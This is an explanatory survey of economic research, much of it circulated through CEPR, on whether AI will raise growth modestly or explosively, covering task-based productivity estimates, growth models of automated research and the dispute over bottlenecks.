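# CEPR research on AI and economic growth: modest gains or explosive growth

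## What CEPR publishes on AI and growth, and the economics behind it

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) is a non-profit network of more than 2,000 economists, based in Paris. The economist Richard Portes founded it in 1983 to improve economic policy-making in Europe. Its fellows keep their posts at universities, central banks and international organisations, and CEPR circulates their work. CEPR takes no institutional policy positions, so it has no forecast of its own for how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth. Economists who publish or speak there have made many forecasts, which differ greatly.

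At the low end, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At the high end, some growth models have AI take over research, including the research that improves AI, and in some of them output becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, run one simulation where that happens around 2060, although their main finding is that growth accelerates slowly. Most of the gap between the low and high results comes from a few assumptions about how an economy combines different kinds of work and how it produces new ideas.

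### Where the work appears

CEPR discussion papers are working papers, such as Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. CEPR publishes more than 1,000 a year without requiring referee approval, and fellows use them to get early criticism of their research. Some are later published in refereed journals, often years afterward. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by van Reenen, Bloom and colleagues, joined the series in 2017 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

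VoxEU, CEPR's policy site, carries short columns in which researchers summarise longer work for policymakers and journalists. One column, *From AI investment to GDP growth* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga 2026), condenses an accounting study of AI investment into a few pages and covers the dispute over long-run growth in one sentence. Columns and episodes of the VoxTalks podcast convey a paper's claims better than its assumptions. In the episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Phillips and Korinek (2026) discuss a model of AI automating AI research, which Korinek built with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The four released it as a working paper in January 2026. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, leads CEPR's Research Policy Network on AI, a group of researchers who study the technology's economic effects. He also sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the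 AI company Anthropic.

CEPR's refereed outlet is the journal *Economic Policy*, which it owns jointly with CESifo, a research group in Munich, and Sciences Po in Paris. The journal invited Acemoglu to present his paper at its April 2024 panel meeting in Brussels and printed it the following year. From 2026 the journal appears online only, twice a year, and its editor commissions every article, though external referees still assess them. The new format follows the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, an American series.

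Several works central to the debate first appeared outside CEPR. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published their model of AI as automation in 2019, in a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) was an NBER working paper before the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published it in its summer issue. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft on a Stanford website, though they thank participants at a CEPR meeting on macroeconomics and growth for comments.

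### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Forecasts in this debate often use different measures of productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises only when the same inputs yield more. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker, and it also rises when each worker gets more equipment. Labour productivity growth equals TFP growth plus the growth of capital per worker multiplied by capital's share of income.

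Jones and Tonetti report that TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023 and that capital earned 35% of income. If capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker, as it roughly does over long periods, labour productivity grows by 1.2 divided by labour's income share of 0.65, or about 1.85% a year. A forecast of labour productivity growth can therefore be about 50% higher than a forecast of TFP growth for the same technology, once investment has caught up.

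The more important distinction is between a technology that raises the level of output once and one that raises the rate at which output grows. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a level effect. Spread over ten years, it looks like slightly faster growth, but nothing in the calculation makes that continue into year eleven. A lasting growth effect keeps growth higher every year, and the gains compound.

Jones points out that US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, semiconductors and the internet. That is some reason to expect AI to raise the level of income without changing its growth rate. The record may show that no technology changes the rate. It is equally possible that growth would have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI might keep it at 2% for a while longer. Jones himself thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible.

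Small differences in growth rates are hard to picture, so take an income of $50,000 and a growth rate of 2% without AI.

| Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year | Income after ten years | Gain over the path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,950 | – |
| 0.07 | $61,370 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | $65,260 | 7% |
| 10 | $155,290 | 155% |

The second row is roughly Acemoglu's figure, and the third matches the estimate Aghion and Simon Bunel gave in reply. A gain of $420 after a decade would be very hard to detect in the national accounts, which governments routinely revise by more than that. In the last row, income doubles about every six years, compared with every 35 years at 2% growth.

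### Tasks, substitution and weak links

Acemoglu starts from the task model of production, as do Jones and Tonetti. In this model, output requires many tasks, and either labour or capital can do each of them. Tilling the soil, for example, is a task that farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Automation is the movement of tasks from labour to capital, and a firm automates a task when machines become the cheaper way to do it.

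Jones and Tonetti point out that when a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two methods cost the same, so a smooth switch in itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves slowly or not at all.

How much a better machine adds to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software makes a convenient example, since it accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Let S be the amount of software and R the amount of everything else, and set both of them, and output Y, equal to 1 today. With an elasticity of one half, the standard production function takes a simple form:

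1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/R

If software becomes free and unlimited while R stays at 1, the first term vanishes, Y rises to 1/0.98, and the economy is about 2% richer. More generally, if tasks with a share s of GDP become unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). For any other elasticity σ below one, the factor is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ).

If the elasticity is instead exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it gets. Output is then S^0.02 × R^0.98, which has no ceiling.

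| Amount of software | Gain in output, elasticity of one half | Gain in output, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Ten times | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| A million times | 2.0% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | no limit |

Even under Cobb-Douglas, adding software raises output slowly when software's share is small. Doubling output through software alone would require about a quadrillion times as much software. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, the first doubling of software produces half of all the gains that software can ever produce.

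Jones calls this limit "weak links", meaning essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back total output, however productive the other tasks become. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares an economy to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour and others could not.

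The same equation also yields Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When software becomes ten times as abundant, its share of spending falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Each further improvement in software then adds less to aggregate growth, which weights every activity by its share of spending. As slow-improving activities come to take up nearly the whole economy, overall growth drifts towards their pace.

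The best evidence in Jones and Tonetti that the elasticity is below one comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers as a factor of production fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The share would have stayed level under Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is one, and risen with a higher elasticity. They settle on 0.3, which is also the average in one survey of the literature for substitution between labour and capital. This is decent evidence about past computers, but it is less certain that it applies to a technology that might do far more of the tasks around it.

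That question matters because the formula is very sensitive to the share s. If AI made all cognitive work unlimited, and such work accounted for a third of GDP, output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of one half and by about 19% with an elasticity of 0.3. With a share of 95% and an elasticity of one half, output would rise twentyfold. At a share of 100%, no weak links would remain to limit output.

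The calculation also keeps the numbers low by holding everything outside the automated tasks fixed, so the people and machines that used to produce software do nothing afterwards. If they moved to other tasks and were just as useful there, R would rise by 2% too and the total gain would be about 4%. In the cognitive-work example, with an elasticity of one half, the same change would raise the gain from 50% to 125%. Former accountants would probably be less useful at plumbing than they were at accounting, so the true gain should lie between the lower and higher figures, all of which are effects on the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

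### How research produces growth

For a lasting effect on the growth rate, AI has to change the pace at which new technology arrives. Growth models describe that pace with an idea production function, an equation that says how much new technology comes from research effort and existing knowledge. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use, with Q for the stock of ideas and E for research effort:

new ideas per year = q × E^λ × Q^φ

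Here q is a constant, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds to the production of ideas. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas. If φ is below one, that rate falls as knowledge accumulates unless research effort keeps rising. To hold idea growth steady, effort has to grow (1−φ)/λ times as fast as ideas. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so in their model research effort must grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas.

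Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to research, and the standard illustration is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The steady exponential growth in transistor counts came from exponential growth in research effort. Phillips and Korinek report that the scientific workforce on chips has had to grow by roughly 8% a year, doubling every nine years.

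No country can double its scientists every nine years forever. But if machines can do the research, research effort no longer depends on the number of people. More ideas raise output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. The central question for models that predict very fast growth is whether this loop outpaces diminishing returns. Weak links can limit research too, since it consists of tasks like any other production. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

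### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

In the growth models, explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising. The extreme form is a singularity, where output becomes infinite in finite time, and this is what Jones and Tonetti mean by an explosion. Other authors call growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year.

To compare the two definitions, suppose an economy's growth rate starts at 2% and rises in proportion to output. After 25 years, output has doubled and growth is 4%. After 45 years, output is ten times its starting level and growth is 20%. Growth passes 30% a little over three years before output becomes infinite in year 50, so for most of the period the economy is explosive by the first definition but not by the second.

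An economy can also clear the threshold easily without its growth accelerating. At a constant 30% growth rate, output would double about every two and a half years but stay finite at every date. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, growth gradually rises to only 2.5% by 2075. Two economists can therefore disagree about whether AI will make growth "explosive" while expecting much the same incomes for the next thirty years.

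## Growth models: the conditions under which AI makes growth explode

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter in a 2019 NBER conference volume, treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has been under way for at least 200 years. They first have to explain why US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable in the twentieth century even as machines took over task after task. In the simplest task model (Cobb-Douglas), both should have risen.

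The chapter's explanation relies on weak links, tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't easily replace them (an elasticity of substitution below one). Suppose firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Each newly automated task adds to capital's share of income, but Baumol's cost disease shrinks the share of spending that goes to tasks already automated, which lowers capital's share. In the chapter's simulation, the two effects eventually balance. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even though the fraction of tasks done by people approaches zero.

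With an elasticity of one half, output cannot exceed L/h², however many machines the economy has, where L is the number of workers and h is the fraction of tasks that people still do. If h halves, this ceiling rises fourfold, because half as many tasks are limited by labor and each of them gets twice as many workers. If h falls by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year without any population growth.

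Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this is a special case, because automation is the only technical progress in it. If the machines also improve, growth or capital's share generally rises over time, and sometimes both do.

The same process of automation in research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. A fixed number of scientists concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding scientists. Suppose the number of scientists grows by 1% a year and φ, the exponent on existing knowledge in the idea production function, is −2. Ideas then grow by a third of a percent a year. If automation adds 2 percentage points to the growth of effective research, ideas grow three times as fast, at a steady 1% a year.

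### Type I and Type II explosions

Growth explodes if machines take over everything, or if weak links constrain growth less than the chapter suggests is likely. The chapter distinguishes two types of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a singularity.

Full automation of goods production leads to Type I. Output is then Y = AK, where K is capital and A is the level of technology. A shortage of workers no longer limits output, so the economy can grow just by building machines that build machines. The growth rate equals the growth rate of A, plus the investment rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. For example, an economy might invest 25% of its output, lose 5% of its capital to wear each year, initially produce one unit of output from three units of capital, and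 improve its technology by 2% a year. It would grow by 5.3% a year at first and by 13.7% a year after 35 years, when technology has doubled.

Full automation of research can produce a Type II singularity. New ideas per year become K × A^φ, so ideas, output and machines can keep increasing one another without scientists. In a simplified version where K moves one for one with A, a singularity occurs only if φ is above zero, and it arrives after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years. Starting from 2% growth, it takes 50 years if φ is 1 and 500 years if φ is 0.1.

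A singularity doesn't require full automation if tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion. Let new capital come from output that grows as A^σ K^α, and new ideas grow as K^β A^φ. Here α is the share of goods tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks that they do, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output (it is not the elasticity of substitution). The singularity happens if

[σ/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

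The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1%. Their product is therefore the percentage by which technology improves again after an initial 1% improvement, and if it exceeds one, each round of improvement is larger than the last. If α, β and φ are all one half, the product is 2σ, so an economy where machines do only half the work can reach a singularity if σ exceeds one half.

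That example uses a value of φ that favors a singularity. With Jones and Tonetti's value of −2, and σ equal to 1, the second bracket is at most a third. Even if machines did all the research, a singularity would then require them to do more than two thirds of the work in goods production.

The partial-automation result is correct, but the last step of its printed proof had a mistake. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

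Aghion and colleagues doubt that these examples describe the real economy. AI may never be able to do some essential tasks, and those tasks would then limit growth. Ideas may also run out faster than AI can find them. An AI might not need to spend years learning what is already known, as scientists do today, but it would draw on the same supply of ideas. Some limits are physical. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but even a superintelligent AI would need electricity, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room to make power plants more efficient.

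Their last objection concerns incentives. Suppose each innovation needs a machine step and then a human step, and each new product displaces the previous one. If AI makes the machine step nearly instant, rivals displace each product almost as soon as it appears. Nobody profits from the human step, so people stop doing it and growth tapers off. This argument depends on particular assumptions about competition, and it applies less easily to government-funded research.

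*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2024), a CEPR discussion paper that reviews this literature, sorts the models by how AI affects capital. In some, AI lets capital "self-replicate" by doing the work of producing goods, as in the Y = AK case. In others, it lets capital "self-improve" by producing knowledge, which speeds growth further. The paper concludes from the literature that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

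### Feedback loops in AI research

The 2019 chapter has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, but diminishing returns differ greatly between fields. In their NBER working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research on AI software, computer hardware and all other technology separately. In the short version on CEPR's VoxEU site, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they write that the intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters".

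The central quantity is the amount of AI labour, which depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much useful work the software gets from that power. In the technological feedback loop, AI labour improves software or chips, which creates more AI labour. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

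Let f be the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over in a sector, with Y for goods production, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for all other research. The letter β now measures diminishing returns: to keep a technology advancing steadily, research effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology. Labour's share of income is 1−α. Growth explodes if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/[(1−α)βA] > 1

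Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Once ordinary capital has caught up, output rises by fY percent, and spending on chips rises with it. Software improves by fS/βS percent, hardware by fH/βH percent and other technology by fA/βA percent. Dividing this last gain by labour's share converts it into output, just as it converted TFP growth into labour productivity growth earlier. Each of these gains increases AI labour again. If the terms sum to more than one, the initial 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of more than 1%.

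Davidson and colleagues set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. βH, the hardware figure, is low because chips have improved about five times as fast as the research effort behind them has grown. With a labour share of 60%, full automation of all four sectors would bring the sum to 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54, or 7.54. The threshold for explosive growth is 1/7.54, or about 0.13.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
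|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Goods production only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54 | out of reach |

The labour share hardly matters here, since any value between 50% and 75% still gives 13%. Two thirds of the total comes from hardware. Phillips and Korinek noted on the podcast that the AI companies plan to concentrate on software.

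In the VoxEU column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. In the formula, the weights are 5 and 1, so the effect is only five times as large. The ratio between hardware research and other research is about nine (5 against 0.54), so they may have meant other research instead of final goods. This discrepancy does not affect the thresholds.

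Below the threshold, the effect of automation rises faster as AI does more tasks. If AI does 4% of tasks everywhere, the sum is 0.30, and successive rounds of feedback turn an extra 1% of AI labour into about 1.4%. At 8% of tasks, they turn it into 2.5%, and at 12%, into more than 10%. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks doubles growth.

In the simulation that attracts the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. Fully automating software research brings the sum to exactly 1, and the 5% elsewhere adds 0.33. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

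### How firm the thresholds are

The six-year result is fragile because software research is right at the threshold. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, fully automating software research would contribute 0.67, the sum would be just under 1, and there would be no singularity. Nobody knows βS precisely enough to rule this out. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality has fallen by about two thirds a year, so the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year. That estimate measures progress, but calculating βS also requires the growth rate of research effort, and it isn't obvious what to count as effort.

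Research effort can be measured by the number of researchers, but AI companies also use computing power for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same tripling and cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing going to its own coding models had grown a hundredfold over six months. If effort including computing power is growing much faster than headcount, and progress has not sped up to match, βS is higher than 1 and the threshold is further away.

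The hardware number is based on decades of data, but it measures progress in chip design and manufacture. An improved chip adds no AI labour until a factory produces it in quantity, and the formula has no term for the time it takes to build a factory or connect a data centre to the grid.

Passing the threshold also doesn't determine when growth explodes. Near it, each round of feedback returns only slightly more than the last, and Davidson and colleagues accept that output might then take many decades to diverge. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports a shorter horizon than the simulation's: Korinek warns that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The two figures needn't conflict, since his is for the start of an explosion and the simulation's is for infinite output, but neither follows from the 13%.

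### The argument over bottlenecks

The most doubtful premise is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which implies that AI labour keeps the same weight in research however much of it there is. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, that is exactly the threshold for explosive growth. But if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is one half instead of one, a tenfold increase in AI labour cuts its weight from 20% to 2.4%, because the human tasks become the scarce ones. The hardware term then drops from 1 to 0.12, and growth no longer explodes. Jones and Tonetti's evidence from computers points to an elasticity below one.

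Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks of this kind are important, but reply that the 20% need not stay at 20%. If AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, the human tasks dwindle before they can hold back growth. The same mechanism produced steady growth in the 2019 chapter, where machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. For growth to explode, that fraction has to increase as AI improves.

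*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for how quickly AI must take over human research tasks for growth to keep accelerating. Let ε be the elasticity of substitution and μ the percentage by which the human-only share of research tasks shrinks when AI technology advances by 1%. If doubling research effort doubles the flow of new ideas, μ/(1−ε) must exceed β, or the human tasks eventually stop growth from accelerating. With β at 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, every 1% advance in AI has to remove more than 0.5% of the remaining human tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.7%.

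That paper's second condition for explosive growth is that AI also becomes cheaper to run. More capable AI raises the ceiling on research but supplies no extra labour, so the economy can't reach that ceiling through capability alone. If AI improves in only one of these two ways, growth eventually slows.

So the reply is logically sound, but whether it holds in practice depends on μ, which nobody has measured well. Past progress is a limited guide, since AI may automate research tasks quickly up to some point and then get stuck on the last few. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a more practical test within a single company. By its estimates, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if moving from its model Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised research productivity by 15%. That means a 15% gain in research as a whole, which is harder to achieve than researchers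 finishing their own tasks 15% faster.

Another bottleneck would remain even if no tasks were left to humans. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard models let any amount of research happen at once. In practice, two teams that do the same work produce only one idea between them. Experiments also have to run in sequence, so a robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers work on it. An explosion therefore also depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If that ability keeps pace with research effort, the usual conclusions hold. If it lags somewhat, the explosion comes more slowly, and if it lags far enough, automation raises the growth rate but does not make it keep rising. Trammell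 still thinks a technological explosion is likely once machines do the research, but argues that past growth rates alone cannot establish whether or when it will happen.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion and that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they doubt that the economy will follow within 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy and explosive technology growth from automated research. Consumers would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, though they might prefer to spend their gains on land or the company of other people. Someone would have to buy all the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% growth a more reasonable baseline and have bet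 that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

Korinek has since worked on a model with much weaker feedback. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity between tasks at one half and follows the US economy to 2030. Korinek had earlier worked on the explosion model, and his coauthor Charles Jones on the weak-links critique. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, where Korinek, on leave from Virginia, heads research on the economics of transformative AI. The institute is part of Anthropic, an AI company whose advisory council he had joined earlier. The VoxEU column rests on work he did before the move. The institute's paper is more cautious about research than the column is, although an AI company has an obvious interest in how people see its technology.

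In all three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks limit the gain. They call this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot generate a singularity. GDP growth still reaches 15% a year in the most extreme scenario, almost entirely because AI directly does nearly half of today's cognitive work. Very fast growth for a few years therefore doesn't depend on the research loop.

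## Estimates from task data and economic history

Growth models describe the conditions under which AI would make growth explode. Acemoglu asks the narrower question of how much AI will save, over about ten years, on the tasks it can take over or help with. When he wrote, Goldman Sachs was forecasting an extra 1.5 percentage points of US productivity growth a year, and the McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation to add as much as 1.5 to 3.4 points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu's estimate is less than a twentieth of the Goldman forecast.

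### Acemoglu's arithmetic

The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. If an industry that makes up 5% of GDP cuts its costs by 10%, aggregate productivity rises by 0.5%. Workers and machines may then move to other tasks, but the calculation can ignore those moves because an extra hour of work in a competitive economy is worth about the same in every task. Moving a few hours therefore changes total output very little.

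Acemoglu multiplies three numbers:

20% of GDP exposed to AI × 23% of that profitable × 14.4% cost saving = 0.66%

The first comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to assess 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. He then weights each occupation by its total wages.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues. They found that the software would be worth its cost in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this figure to all AI because he has no other source, and he concedes that this is "not an innocuous" step.

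The cost saving is an average of the results of two experiments. With ChatGPT, office workers finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service staff with a custom AI tool resolved queries 14% faster. The average saving is 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up just over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because it covered a very narrow kind of coding. Including it, or allowing for cheaper chips, raises the ten-year total to about 0.9%.

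The dispute over weak links barely affects this result. With these inputs, the gain is 0.67% if tasks cannot replace one another at all and 0.72% in the Cobb-Douglas case. The estimate is low because, in this calculation, AI affects only 4.6% of the economy and makes that part about a seventh cheaper.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that AI learns easily. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, the result depends on the action in a simple way and anyone can check it. In a hard task, the right decision depends on context, and AI has to learn by copying people instead of from measured outcomes. He assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. These assumptions, which he calls speculative, reduce the gain by a fifth, to 0.53%.

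GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in response. If the capital stock grows in step with output, Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or at most 0.90% after the adjustment for hard tasks. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the upper bound is about 1.4% to 1.56%. This further increase doesn't make people better off, since the extra investment comes out of consumption.

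GDP can also mislead because some new AI work earns revenue while harming people. Acemoglu mentions deepfakes, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks. In a rough illustration based on a study of Instagram and TikTok users, AI raises GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%.

### The missing research channel

The formula covers tasks that AI automates and tasks where it makes workers more productive. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do. It also leaves out useful new tasks that AI might create for people, although Acemoglu thinks these new tasks could bring larger gains. He excludes AI's effect on science because he considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years.

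That last choice has held up the least well. AI now does part of the research at the companies that develop it, as OpenAI's fast-growing use of its own coding models shows.

Even a modest improvement in research productivity could raise TFP by more than Acemoglu's whole estimate. Suppose that all TFP growth, 1.2% a year, comes from research, and that AI makes researchers across the economy 10% more productive. With the diminishing returns that Jones and Tonetti assume, TFP would be about 1% higher after ten years.

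The delay between discovery and use supports his case. A new drug or material adds nothing to TFP until firms produce it, which can take most of a decade. Some of the benefit may never appear in TFP. Conversable Economist suggests that extra years of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth.

### Changing the inputs

In *AI and Growth*, a note on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Aghion and Bunel (2024) keep the formula but change its inputs. They take exposure from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which measures it by workers' abilities instead of their tasks and finds about 60% exposed in the United States. They raise the profitable share to 50%, because computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. Averaging all three experiments gives them a labour cost saving of 40%. The result is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage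 points a year.

The table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel (range) | Ten-year TFP gain with this input changed | Gain at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 20% | 60% (18.5–68%) | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% (23–80%) | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% (27–40%) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
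| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 57% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All four | – | – | 6.8% | 12.4% |

The central estimate depends most on exposure, which the two sides measure differently. Acemoglu's 20% excludes every task where AI affects half of the activities or fewer. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. They then apply a saving of 40% to the whole 60%, though the experiments behind the 40% used tasks that suit AI well, such as writing a press release. The typical exposed task is less like these under a broader definition of exposure, so combining the two figures probably overstates the gain.

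Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. The 23% reflects computing costs at the time of the study, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Changing only that input roughly doubles Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.4%.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. The 0.68 they call their median estimate comes from one chosen scenario, not from a distribution of results. In 2024, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, who also modelled adoption rates and the links between industries, estimated TFP growth of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

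Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect from earlier technological waves. When electricity spread through European industry, annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8% before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932. In the United States, digital technology raised it by 0.8 points, from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007. If AI resembles one of these waves, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth.

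These are increases in labour productivity, however. With labour's share of income at 0.65, they correspond to roughly 0.5 to 0.85 points of TFP growth, so the historical estimate is closer to the 0.68 than it first appears. The agreement is still weak evidence, because Aghion and Bunel chose two technologies that succeeded. Both waves also ended, with US productivity growth falling to 1% after 2007, and Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI in producing goods and services to be temporary too.

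The timing is even less certain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories laid out around a central drive shaft had to be rebuilt before each machine could have its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains should arrive about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

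Korinek objects that the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate are dated. Speaking with Phillips on the CEPR podcast, he said the estimate was a reasonable description of the AI of 2024 but left out later progress and AI speeding up its own development. He is right about the cost savings, which come from experiments with GPT-3.5 and other early systems, but less so about exposure, since Eloundou and colleagues included tasks that future software built on language models might do.

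Even if AI were profitable in all of the 20% of tasks exposed to it and eliminated their labour costs, the formula would give about 11% over ten years, or roughly one percentage point a year. A much larger forecast requires AI to spread to other tasks, so it depends on how fast automation spreads, which Jones and Tonetti try to measure.

### How much growth came from automation

No statistical agency records the share of an economy's tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector they studied. Each had to be something people could do in principle and already did in 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining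 human tasks each year.

The accounting uses one equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth combines how fast people get better at their tasks with any gains that machines and workers don't explain. Jones and Tonetti estimate it from labour productivity, which grew 2.3% a year after adjusting for labour's share of income. Automation concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, that effect alone adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year, so baseline growth is at most about −0.1% a year. For TFP to have grown 1.2% a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

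The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour costs are high. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Baumol's cost disease would have pushed capital's share of income almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 points, or 87% before rounding. In agriculture the loss would have been only 28%, partly because capital earns a larger share of income there.

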